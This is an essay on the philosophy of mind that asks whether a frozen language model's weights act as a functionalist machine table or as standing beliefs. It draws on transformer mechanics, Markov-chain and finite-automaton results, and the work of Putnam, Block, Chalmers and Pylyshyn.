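# Frozen weights in language models: transition function or standing beliefs

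## What stays fixed and what changes when a language model runs

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs such a program repeatedly, adding one item to the text each time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model consists of large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that interprets and uses them. The code is short. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the transformer, the dominant design for language models, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Models of the same design therefore differ almost entirely in their weights. Developers set the weights during training and usually leave them unchanged while the model answers questions.

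Two established ideas in the philosophy of mind seem to fit this arrangement, though it is not obvious that they agree with each other. One is that a mind is a system that passes from state to state according to a fixed rule, and the weights look like such a rule. The other is that a mind keeps its beliefs even while it is thinking of none of them, which would make the weights look like a store of beliefs. To assess either idea, we first need to know what the weights do.

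### One prompt, step by step

A language model works on tokens, the common words and pieces of words that make up its vocabulary. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and 124,439,808 weights. GPT-2 splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word. A model's context is the tokens on which it bases its next prediction, including any it has produced itself.

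GPT-2's weights include a table with 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The program then looks up the entries for the prompt's five tokens and adds to each entry further weights that mark the token's position in the sequence. This produces five lists of 768 numbers, one per token. These 3,840 numbers are the first activations, which are temporary numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input. They depend on the prompt, whereas the table is the same for every prompt.

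The activations then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2, and each layer revises them in two stages. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For the last token, "is", the layer multiplies the token's current list by one block of weights to get a query, q. It multiplies the list of every token up to and including "is" by a second block to get keys, k₁ to k₅, and by a third to get values. It then works out how much each token t should contribute:

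α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all five tokens, so the five α's add up to 1. The layer mixes the values in these proportions and adds the result to the activations at "is". Several attention heads, each with its own blocks of weights, do this in parallel at every token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, follow common usage in also calling the proportions α "weights", since they weight a sum, but the α's are activations. The program computes them anew for each input, using queries and keys produced by blocks of weights that stay fixed.

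The second stage is a small feed-forward network, often called an MLP, that processes each token's list separately. It multiplies the list by a block of weights, applies a fixed curve to the results, multiplies by another block, and adds the outcome to the original list.

At the end of the stack, the program compares the list at "is" with the entry for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same table here as at the start, while other models keep a separate one. The comparison gives 50,257 scores, which a standard formula turns into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, p_θ(next token | context), where θ stands for all the weights. The whole computation from context to distribution is called a forward pass. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, an arrow marks each point where the program assigns a new value, and every arrow in the forward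 pass assigns values to activations, not weights.

*Generating text*, a chapter of an online book on building language models, gives the next-token distribution for this exact prompt in a 20-layer model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The token for "Paris" gets about 98 percent of the probability, and the top five tokens together get just over 99 percent.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, transplanted activations to find where a model gets from "France" to "Paris". The method is to run a model on "The capital of Japan is", copy the activations at one token in one layer, and put them in the corresponding place during a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer switches to "Tokyo", those activations were carrying the country. Agarwal did this for capitals and seven other kinds of prompt, such as past tenses and chemical symbols, in four models of between roughly 3 and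 8 billion weights. In the early and middle layers, a transplant at the country's own token (or its counterpart in the other prompts) switched the answer 90 to 100 percent of the time, while a transplant at the last token switched it in only about 2.4 percent of cases. In the late layers the pattern reversed. What the prompt asks for, such as a capital rather than a language, took effect at the last token earlier than the country did. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B this happened at layer 10 for the request and layer 20 for the country, and the gap ranged from 10 to 16 layers across the four models. So the model forms the answer over the course of the pass. Since Agarwal altered only activations, the same weights produced "Paris" in one run and "Tokyo" in the next.

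It is less clear which weights supply the link between the country and its capital. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents an idealized picture in which feed-forward weights directly encode factual associations, and an association comes into play whenever the matching feature is active. This picture does not hold uniformly across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking the early feed-forward stages badly impairs recall in most GPT models, while in most Qwen models blocking the early attention stages does the most damage. Two Llama models differ from each other in which stages matter most. In every case, though, the program reads these weights without changing them.

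To choose the next token, the program draws one at random from the distribution, often after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature (τ). Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ), so a low τ favours the likeliest tokens and τ = 1 changes nothing. The program then adds the token to the context and runs another forward pass. Most of the time the context is now "The capital of France is Paris". Once in a while it is "The capital of France is also", and in the model that *Generating text* describes, the probability is then spread fairly evenly over a few continuations. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in the distribution comes from that one token in the context.

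A token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so later tokens do not change them. In practice, the program therefore saves the keys and values it has computed in a KV cache and reuses them when it processes each new token. The cache contains only saved activations, which the program could recompute from the context and the weights if the cache were deleted, although it persists from one step to the next and can look like a memory that the model writes to.

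Some large models use only a small fraction of their fixed weights for each token. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a programming model from the software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The model is a mixture of experts, which means the network selects a few of its blocks for each token and skips the rest. About 97 percent of the weights are therefore unused in a given step, but they remain in the model and may be used for another token.

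### Training, fine-tuning and use

Training also consists of forward passes, but each of them ends differently. The training program runs the model on text whose continuation it already has, and computes a loss: for each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 0.98 it would add only 0.02. The program then carries out a step that has no counterpart in use:

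θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ)

Each training update shifts every weight in θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the shift. During use, the only lasting assignment in Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode is x ← [x, y], which appends the new token y to the context x.

Developers train a language model in stages. In Millière and Buckner's account, pretraining uses internet-scale collections of text and code, often trillions of words, and produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To make a chatbot, developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further, first on selected examples of prompts and good responses and then on responses that people have ranked. Once the model is in use, its weights are frozen, meaning that nothing changes them while it runs. Keeping the weights fixed is a practice, and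 developers could still train them further.

The same information can therefore reach an answer through the weights or through the prompt, and *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two routes. In the first, the experimenters train a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then ask questions without supplying the facts, so any effect of the training must come from the changed weights. In the second, they leave the original weights θ₀ alone and put the fact f in the prompt before the question x. The answer then comes from π_θ₀(· | f ⊕ x), where π is the model's distribution and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. A good answer may look the same either way, but only the effect of training remains after the context is cleared.

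*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for freezing the weights even though the world keeps changing. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights, and a model with different weights has not been through them. Another reason is habit. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods by which models keep learning, traces much of the older work to an assumption that learning happens in a separate stage before deployment and that the parameters store its results.

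That assumption no longer holds everywhere. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method that updates a small set of "fast weights" inside the network while the model reads its prompt, leaving most of the weights frozen. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) interprets work of this kind as a sign that the division between training and use is giving way to a continuum of timescales. Each version of Cursor's Composer, by contrast, is entirely frozen while it serves users, but it may soon be replaced. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, adjust all the weights in response, test the result and release it, as often as every five hours.

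### Functionalism and the two readings

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example. It describes pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of neural activity may play that part. On this account, a silicon creature with a state that played the same part would also be in pain, however little its hardware resembled a brain. Functionalism therefore lets us ask about a language model's mental states without first settling whether a computer is made of the right material, though the answer may still be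 that it has none.

One reading takes the weights, θ, to be the rule by which a language model moves between states. In an early form of functionalism, Hilary Putnam likened a mind to an automaton whose machine table specifies what each state and input lead to, and θ seems to play the same role. Given the context "The capital of France is", it fixes the probability of every possible next context. The state changes as the model runs, but the rule stays fixed because it is a rule. On this reading, the weights are not something the system thinks or believes at any time, even if they determine what it will do. When the model answers "Paris", that is a fact about where the rule leads from a certain context.

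The other reading is that the weights store the system's beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes active attitudes from dispositional ones, which a person has even while they are inactive. Chalmers, for example, believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. The paper suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode the active attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. On this reading, the link between France and Paris is in the system before any prompt arrives, and the prompt only activates it. Chalmers makes the suggestion in two brief parentheses and does not argue for it in that passage. The paper also allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have, so it can discuss what a system represents as true while leaving open whether the system has a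 mind or believes anything in the full sense.

Both readings fit the walk-through above equally well. On either one, the weights persist, the activations come and go, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 98 percent. The readings differ on what happens when somebody changes the weights. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it completes the prompt with "Lyon". If the weights are a store of beliefs, the developer has replaced a true belief with a false one, perhaps disturbing others, but the mind is still the same one, just as a person can change their mind about a capital and remain the same person. If the weights are the rule, and each state is defined by what the rule makes it lead to, then a new rule brings new states with it. Taken strictly, that would mean that a new mind has replaced the old one. Depending on the reading, someone who works with Composer from morning to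 evening has dealt with either one mind whose opinions shifted during the day or several minds in succession.

It may also matter what one counts as the mind. In the seminar talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of the conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. On that view, the question about changed weights becomes whether the user is still talking to the same entity after an operator swaps the weights halfway through a conversation.

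## The weights as a machine table

In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism rather than a physical or chemical state of the brain. He argued against the brain-state view on the grounds that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, and it would be surprising if their very different brains were in the same physical state whenever they did. He took the notion of a functional state from the theory of computing machines.

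### Putnam's definitions and Block's parity machine

Putnam starts from the Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves between a finite number of states according to fixed instructions and reads and prints symbols on a tape. His Probabilistic Automaton has sensory inputs and motor outputs instead of a tape, and its instructions may give only probabilities for the next state. Its Machine Table contains an instruction for every combination of a state and a complete set of inputs, and each instruction gives the probability of each next state and each output.

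Putnam uses what he calls a Description to apply the idea of an abstract automaton to an actual organism or device. A Description of a system is any true statement that the system has distinct states S₁, S₂, … Sₙ, related to one another and to its inputs and outputs by the probabilities in a given Machine Table. That table is the system's Functional Organization, and the state the system is in at a given time is its Total State. Both are relative to the Description, because one system can realize many automata at once.

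A Description identifies states only implicitly, by the probabilities that connect them, and leaves open what they are made of. Putnam remarks that everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description. Having a machine table is therefore no evidence of a mind, and the hypothesis about pain depends on what kind of table an organism has. Putnam suggests that the table would have to include something like a preference ordering and something like an inductive logic, so that the machine can learn from experience. A system with a fixed table can therefore learn, as long as the table provides for states that depend on what has happened to the system.

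Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, illustrates the idea with a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states, one input and two outputs:

| Input | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | emit "Odd", go to S₂ | emit "Even", go to S₁ |

The machine starts in S₁. The first 1 makes it emit "Odd" and go to S₂, the second makes it emit "Even" and go back to S₁, and so on. According to Block, the table contains everything there is to know about S₁. To be in S₁ is to have some property P, where there is another property Q such that a machine with P that receives a 1 emits "Odd" and switches to Q, and a machine with Q that receives a 1 emits "Even" and switches to P. P might be the position of a gear in one machine and a voltage in another. A functionalist holds that pain or belief is like S₁ in this respect, but with a far larger table.

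At any moment the machine is in S₁ or S₂, and the table is not a further state it can be in. If a language model's weights are its machine table, they should not count as one of the model's states either.

### Contexts as states

To test that, we need an automaton that describes a language model. The natural choice for its states is the set of possible contexts. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window, so when the window is full the oldest token has to go. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) writes σ(c, a) for the context that results from adding token a to context c and dropping the oldest token. The probability of passing from c to another context c′ is then

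P(c → c′) = Σ p(a | c), summed over the tokens a for which σ(c, a) = c′.

Only the current context appears on the right-hand side, so the contexts form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step's probabilities depend only on the present state. *Drift and selection* gives this formula for n-gram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the last few, but it also holds for a transformer if p is the next-token distribution p_θ. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) states the equivalence for any language model with a maximum window, and pads short contexts with a NULL symbol so that every state has the same length.

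Putnam's automata also have inputs, and here the inputs are the tokens that a user types. If the user adds token a, the context changes from c to σ(c, a) with certainty. That part of the table is the same for every model with the same vocabulary and window. The weights make a difference only where there is no input and the model produces the next token itself.

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is computationally equivalent to a finite state machine, an automaton with a finite list of states and no other memory. The paper credits an earlier version of the result to other researchers and gives its own proof. It assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same context, as it does at temperature zero.

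One half of the proof shows that a finite state machine can do whatever the model does. The machine has one state for each possible context of C tokens. The vocabulary and C are finite, so there are finitely many states. When the model reads t₁, …, t_C and produces t_{C+1}, the machine moves from the state for (t₁, …, t_C) to the state for (t₂, …, t_{C+1}). When a user adds a token, the machine moves to the state for the context that includes it. The machine's state therefore matches the model's context at every step.

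The other half shows that a language model with a two-token window can do whatever a given finite state machine does. Its vocabulary contains the names of the machine's states and the machine's input symbols. When the context is a state name followed by an input, the model produces the name of the machine's next state. For Block's machine, the vocabulary could be "Even", "Odd" and "1", with "Even" as the name of S₁. The context starts as "Even". The user adds "1", and the model continues "Even 1" with "Odd". If the user adds another "1", the window holds "Odd 1" and the model produces "Even".

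This construction assumes that the model can compute any function from contexts to tokens, which a transformer might not be able to do. Cui, Wei and He (2026) show in *Position* that transformers can do this for context windows of two tokens. For any function from pairs of tokens to tokens, some transformer always gives the correct token its highest score.

When the program samples its tokens at random, the table is probabilistic, as Putnam's definition allows. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves the equivalence in this form and also extracts a complete table from a trained network. The researchers trained a small GPT-like model on a sequence of forty 0s and 1s in which each digit depended on the three before it. With a window of three, there are only 14 contexts: two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. They prompted the model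 with each one and recorded the probability of moving from each context to every other.

These results apply to a model whose window is its only memory, but many products add other memory. Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as a fixed transformer, a rule for choosing a token from the transformer's output distribution, and a context manager, which is the software that decides what text goes into the window. If the context manager replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the system is still no more powerful than a finite state machine. But it could keep a long input in a queue, feeding the transformer from the front and adding new tokens at the back. Such systems can do anything a Turing machine can with a tape proportional in length to the input. With an external memory to read and write, the system can match any Turing machine. If the context manager can run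 Python programs, the system has that power whatever the transformer contributes.

Such systems still fit Putnam's framework, because a Turing machine also has a finite table and only its tape is unlimited. Block similarly argues in *Troubles with Functionalism* that if people are full-power Turing machines, part of the tape must be our environment.

### Four rows from two numbers

A toy model shows how weights relate to the rows of a table. Suppose that the vocabulary is just a and b and the window holds two tokens. The model gives "a" a score, which is the sum of 2 if the last token is a and −1 if the token before it is a. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

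p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The probability of b is whatever remains. The numbers 2 and −1 are the model's only weights, and they generate this table:

| Context | Score for a | Probability of a | Next context if a | Next context if b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 | aa | ab |
| ba | 2 | 0.88 | aa | ab |
| ab | −1 | 0.27 | ba | bb |
| bb | 0 | 0.50 | ba | bb |

After ab, for example, the last token is b and the one before it is a, so the score is −1 and the probability of a is 0.27. If the model produces a, the context becomes ba, and the probability of another a rises to 0.88.

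Neither weight corresponds to a single row. If we raise the 2 to 3, the probability of a rises to 0.88 after aa and 0.95 after ba, and the other two rows don't change. We cannot change the row for aa alone, because its score is always the sum of the scores for ba and ab. The two weights can therefore produce only some of the combinations of four probabilities that someone could enter in the table by hand.

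Merging contexts that the model treats alike can shrink a table. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) recall a classic theorem about when such merging is possible in automata. In the smallest automaton that recognizes a given language, two beginnings of a string share a state exactly when no continuation distinguishes them. If the toy model's second weight were 0, aa and ba would have identical rows, as would ab and bb, and two states would be enough. With a weight of −1, all four probabilities differ, so no contexts can be merged.

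The table grows much faster than the list of weights. If we extend the toy model's window to 20 tokens, with one weight per position, 20 weights generate 2²⁰ rows, or just over a million. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 would allow 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full contexts, each with its own row of 100,000 probabilities. Cursor's Composer 2.5, by comparison, has about 10¹² weights. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the table for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. GPT-3's training text contained about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so nearly all the rows are for contexts that never appeared in training.

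Most of these contexts are gibberish, but the number of linguistically valid ones is still very large. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* estimates it at roughly T·b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size, K is the window length and b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given one. If b were as low as 10, our example would still have about 10¹⁰⁰⁴ valid contexts. The table must also include the gibberish, because a user may type it and the model will then produce some distribution over next tokens.

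### Being, encoding and realizing the table

Calling the weights a machine table could mean that they are the table, that they encode it compactly, or that they help a physical machine realize it.

The claim that the weights are the table is nearly true of a simple n-gram model. Such a model counts how often each word followed each short sequence of words in the training text and stores the resulting probabilities for each sequence, so its parameters are the entries in its table. The claim is false for a transformer, mainly because none of its weights is an entry in the table. The table's huge number of rows makes the difference easier to see, but the claim would be false even for a tiny network with more weights than contexts.

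A transformer's weights also cannot be the table, because the table's probabilities depend on the temperature as well as the weights. Zekri and colleagues computed the table of their small network at three temperatures, and the same weights gave a different table each time. At a temperature of 1, the chain needed about 300 steps to settle into its long-run distribution over contexts. At 2 it needed about 30, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million.

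Ordinary machines can be described by a table of states that they don't contain. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing describes a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. A table of six entries gives the next position for every combination of position and lever setting. Turing then estimates that the computer at Manchester, which could store about 165,000 binary digits, had about 10^50,000 possible states, because its store could hold any combination of symbols. A table with a row for each state could not have fitted into that store. The store instead contained a program, which Turing confusingly calls a "table of instructions", and the machine repeatedly obeyed the same few instructions in different states. A transformer's weights and code are much more like this program than like the table of states.

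The weights can be said to encode the table relative to a program that can unpack it, roughly as a compressed file encodes a document. Anyone who has the weights, the code for the forward pass, the temperature and the rule for dropping old tokens can work out any row by running the model on the corresponding context.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove how compact an encoding of this kind can be. They study a simplified transformer in which each attention step picks out a single position, and which accepts or rejects strings of any length instead of generating text. For some families of languages, as the transformer's size n grows, the smallest automaton that recognizes the same language grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ). Merging equivalent states cannot close this gap, because the automaton is already as small as possible. The proof relies on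 transformers that can handle counters with doubly exponentially large values.

A compact encoding has two drawbacks, however. First, it makes the table hard to inspect. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that even finding out whether a given transformer accepts any string at all can take doubly exponential time, on standard assumptions about the difficulty of computation. Second, most tables have no such encoding. A trillion 16-bit weights have about 10^(5 × 10¹²) possible settings, but there are 2^(10⁵⁰⁰⁰) possible tables with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows and just two options per row. A real model, like the toy one, can therefore have only a minute fraction of the tables that its vocabulary and window allow.

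Encoding a table is still different from realizing it. A system realizes a table only if its physical states follow one another as the table specifies, and not by coincidence. Block imagines shouting "one" at a bucket of water twice. Afterwards we could label the water's condition S₁ at the first shout and S₂ at the second, label the heat it gave off "Odd" the first time and "Even" the second, and claim that the bucket had detected parity. But these labels fit only what happened, whereas a real parity machine would also have behaved correctly if the inputs had been different.

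Philosophers dispute how strict the requirement should be. Putnam argued in later work that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, which would make the notion of implementation useless for a theory of mind. Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. Rescorla (2016) proposes in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that a system implements a computational model if the model describes it accurately, which requires the system to move reliably between states according to the model's instructions.

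A server running a language model meets both Block's and Rescorla's conditions because it would respond as the table specifies to any context, including those it will never receive. The weights are a large part of the reason, since the program uses them to compute every response. However, the weights alone do not realize the table. A copy of them on an unused disk encodes the table but is not in any of the table's states and does not move between them. Turing's wheel, by contrast, realizes its table although no part of it encodes that table.

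The parts of a system can also divide the work in very different ways. Block imagines a body like yours whose head contains a crowd of little men instead of a brain. Each man implements one square of a machine table that describes you. For instance, when the card on the wall reads "G" and light I₁₇ comes on, one man presses button O₁₉₁ and changes the card to "M". If he fell asleep, only that square of the table would fail. The weights of a transformer do not divide up the table this way. Even in a mixture of experts like Composer 2.5, the model uses each block of weights in an enormous number of contexts.

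The weights encode the machine table for the program that runs them, and in a running machine they help to realize it, but they are not the table itself. Putnam's theory depends on the realization. A Description is a statement about a system's states and how they lead to one another, and it can be true whether or not the system contains a compressed copy of its own table. If we take contexts as the states, the weights are the same in every state, so they cannot distinguish one total state from another.

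## Where the table ends and the state begins

If we take contexts as a language model's states, the weights are not part of any state. We could also describe the same server in a way that makes the weights part of every state. Putnam defined total states only relative to a Description, so his definitions allow both. If weights really are more like a rule than a set of beliefs, there should be a reason other than convenience to choose one description over the other.

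### Three descriptions of one model

We can write one step of a language model as F(θ, s, x), where θ is the weights, s is the current context and x is the input. The input is blank when the model produces a token itself. F gives the probability of each possible next context.

The weights θ of a frozen model don't change, so we can build them into the rule and write it as F_θ(s, x). The states are then just the contexts. We call this the built-in description.

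We can also count the weights and the context together as the state. The rule then becomes a function G, which picks the next context s′ with the probabilities in F(θ, s, x) and copies θ unchanged:

G((θ, s), x) = (θ, s′)

This is the carried description, because every step carries the weights over into the next state.

The built-in and carried descriptions predict the same behaviour. Suppose both start from the same context and receive the same inputs. At the first step, both give each next context the probability in F(θ, s, x). The carried state then contains a new context but the same θ, so the probabilities also agree at the second step and at every later step. This argument assumes only that θ stays fixed. If a model updated its weights during use, the built-in description would predict incorrectly after the first update.

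The toy model with weights 2 and −1 shows how the tables differ. Its built-in table has four rows, one for each context. In the carried table, each state also includes the weights, as in (2, −1, ab), and there are states for every other possible pair of weights. If each weight is a 16-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion pairs and 17 billion states. Each pair has its own block of four rows, and no transition leads from one block to another. A run that starts with the weights 2 and −1 stays in its own block, so nobody could tell from the run whether the other blocks exist.

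We can also treat part of the context as part of the rule. Many chatbots start every conversation with the same instructions from the developer, called a system prompt. If the software always keeps these instructions in the context window, we can count only the rest of the conversation as the state. A sentence such as "Answer politely" would then belong to the machine table, even though the model processes it the same way as the rest of the text.

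A third description starts from the computer. Turing proved that a universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a coded description of that machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, call a universal machine "rule-explicit" about the machine it simulates, because it has a representation of that machine's rules. The simulated machine need not represent its own rules, which may simply be wired in. They add that stored-program computers let programs serve as data in the same way.

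On this loaded description, the machine table belongs to the inference program, the software that carries out the forward pass, and the weight file is data in memory. The table contains instructions such as "fetch the next number, multiply, add the result to the total". Producing one token with GPT-2 takes more than a hundred million multiplications, so one step of F corresponds to a very large number of steps of this machine. With a different weight file, the same program would run a different model of the same design.

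| Description | Rule | State | Effect of a different weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | F with θ fixed | the context | a different machine |
| Carried | F, plus copying θ | weights and context | the same machine in a different state |
| Loaded | the inference program | place in the program and contents of memory | the same machine with different data |

The comparison with a universal machine is imperfect in two ways. A universal machine's tape can list the simulated machine's instructions one by one, but no individual weight is an entry in a language model's table. Fodor and Pylyshyn also distinguish the data structures a machine transforms from its rules for transforming them. The inference program transforms activations and extends the context but only reads the weights, so it uses them much as it would use a rule, even though the computer stores them as data.

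*p on functionalism* (2023) quotes a 1988 passage in which Putnam recalls that the original version of his theory defined mental states by "Turing machine states and loadings of the memory". By that definition, the weights contribute to the model's mental states only if we describe them as loaded into memory rather than built in.

We could also draw the line a level further down, at the processor. Putnam describes the modern digital computer as a particularly effective realization of a universal Turing machine. At this level, the inference program is itself data, and the only fixed rule is the processor's instruction set. But the same processor could run a spreadsheet, so a table at this level would describe nothing specific to language models.

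### The best description

*What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor, 1972) examines and rejects the theory that psychological states are machine-table states. On this theory, every organism with a psychology has a unique best description, and each of its psychological states is identical with one of the machine-table states in that description. Block and Fodor explain that the theory needs a best description because a merely true one can miss everything of interest. Everything realizes what they call the null machine, which has one state and stays in it, as long as we count nothing that happens as a change of state.

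Block and Fodor also deny that descriptions that predict the same behaviour must be equally good. If an organism consists of several automata working in parallel, one can construct a single automaton equivalent to all of them together, but they insist that the set and the single automaton cannot both be the best description of the organism. By the same reasoning, the built-in and carried descriptions cannot both be best, even though they predict the same outputs.

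It is harder to say which description is best. The theory requires the best description to have states that match the psychological states one to one. But to apply that requirement to a language model, we would already need to know whether its weights contribute to its psychology.

We might instead prefer the smallest description that still predicts the model's behaviour. This would exclude the null machine, which cannot respond differently in different contexts, and favour the built-in description over the carried one. But Chalmers points out that any two automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way also implement a common, simpler automaton. So if a system's mental states came from the simplest automaton that accounts for its behaviour, systems with the same behaviour would always have the same mental states. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that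 having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

Block and Fodor suggest looking to scientific laws. Physicists classify particles by their charge rather than their distance from the North Pole because only charge appears in fundamental laws. Similarly, psychological laws should determine which differences between states matter. In a single frozen model, θ is the same at every step, so laws about how one state leads to another need not treat θ as a variable. A researcher who compares many models, or follows one model through training, may well need laws that do. The best description would then depend on the range of cases the laws have to cover. Block and Fodor find the claim that each organism has a unique best model interesting but not obviously true. Putnam likewise expected the difficult step to be finding a "normal form", a standard way of describing the psychology of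 different organisms.

### Implementing a table with weights in its states

Chalmers's account of implementation gives a more objective test. Like Block in the bucket example, he requires every row of the table to correctly describe what the system would do in that case, even if the case never arises.

An ordinary server satisfies the conditionals of the built-in table. The carried table requires much more, because it also has rows for every other setting of the weights. Those rows hold only if the server, with different weights in memory, would compute the probabilities those weights generate. The server satisfies these rows too, because its program uses whatever weights are in memory.

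Now suppose that a manufacturer etches the same weights permanently into a chip. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, an entire program can be hard-wired if it does not need to modify or examine itself, and the same should be true of frozen weights. The chip would give the same answers as the server, but none of its possible states would correspond to different weights. The built-in description would be true of both machines, but the carried description would be true only of the server. This difference is real, but it seems a poor reason to attribute different beliefs to them. It would be strange if the server believed that Paris is the capital of France and the chip did not, merely because nobody could overwrite the chip.

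Something can be a state even if it never changes. Chalmers imagines a physical system with a dial, a part that has many possible positions and stays in whichever one it starts in. He uses it to repair Putnam's argument that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton. A system with a clock and a dial does implement every automaton that has no inputs. The clock's ticks correspond to the successive states in one run of the automaton, and the dial's other positions supply the runs that never happen. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. But the dial's position is still a state, although nothing in the system ever moves it. Frozen weights in a server's memory are like a dial with an enormous number of positions.

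Automata with inputs are still too easy to implement, so Chalmers requires states with internal structure. Each component of a state must correspond to a distinct physical region, and the components must be able to vary independently. The carried description fits this condition because the weights and the context occupy different parts of a server's memory. The built-in description can also meet it, with the tokens of the context as its components. Chalmers admits that the condition is too strict for virtual memory, where a component's location depends on which space is free, and he suggests relaxing it for such cases.

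At least two descriptions therefore pass the test. Chalmers accepts this kind of result. In his view, which automata a system implements is an objective matter, but our choice among them may depend on our purposes.

The account could still decide between the two descriptions, because it requires the conditionals to hold however the system came to be in a given state, perhaps with an exception for extraordinary circumstances. If an operator swaps the weight file, the server stops behaving as F_θ predicts, even in the same context. The built-in description therefore holds only if the swap counts as extraordinary. That is reasonable for a model that serves users unchanged for a year, but less so for Cursor's Composer, whose weights may routinely change every five hours.

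### What beliefs can alter

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted to separate a mind's fixed capacities from what it knows. He called the fixed part its functional architecture, meaning the basic operations and resources with which it processes representations. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he illustrates the distinction with a box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike usually comes before a single one, but the order is reversed after two long-short pairs. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, where a single spike is "e", a double spike is "i" and two long-short pairs are "c", so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The pattern would disappear without any rewiring if the box transmitted French or German, so it is not part of the architecture, though an observer who didn't know the code might think it reveals how the box works.

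Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, turns this into a general test. A function belongs to the architecture only if it is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge cannot influence it. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, adds that an influence counts as penetration only if it makes rational sense given what the person believes. For example, believing that you are about to be audited by the tax authorities may increase your stomach acid. The belief acts only through other beliefs, such as that your records are a mess, and a final mental state that happens to affect the stomach. This does not make digestion penetrable, because chemistry still explains how the acid acts on food.

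We can try the test on a frozen model. The model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If we first add a paragraph about how France moved its capital to Lyon last year, a model that uses the paragraph will output "Lyon", and it may also give Lyon as the location of the president's office. The answer changes to fit the new information while the weights stay the same. The regularity that led from France to Paris is therefore penetrable, like the spelling pattern in the Morse code box, and it counts as something the model represents.

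However, no paragraph in the prompt could have changed the weights themselves, so θ counts as architecture under Pylyshyn's test. The two results are compatible because the test sorts regularities in behaviour, and a single set of weights can support both kinds. Pylyshyn contrasts what we know with the capacities our brains give us, but a trained network does not store the two separately. The same weights may help the model produce grammatical sentences and connect France with Paris.

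Even for a single regularity, the test can be hard to apply. Pylyshyn warns that we observe only the behaviour of the whole system, and a change may come from a component other than the one we are studying. Perhaps some layers of the model still retrieve "Paris" after the paragraph about Lyon, and later layers override them. Then the retrieval would be impenetrable even though the paragraph changed the answer.

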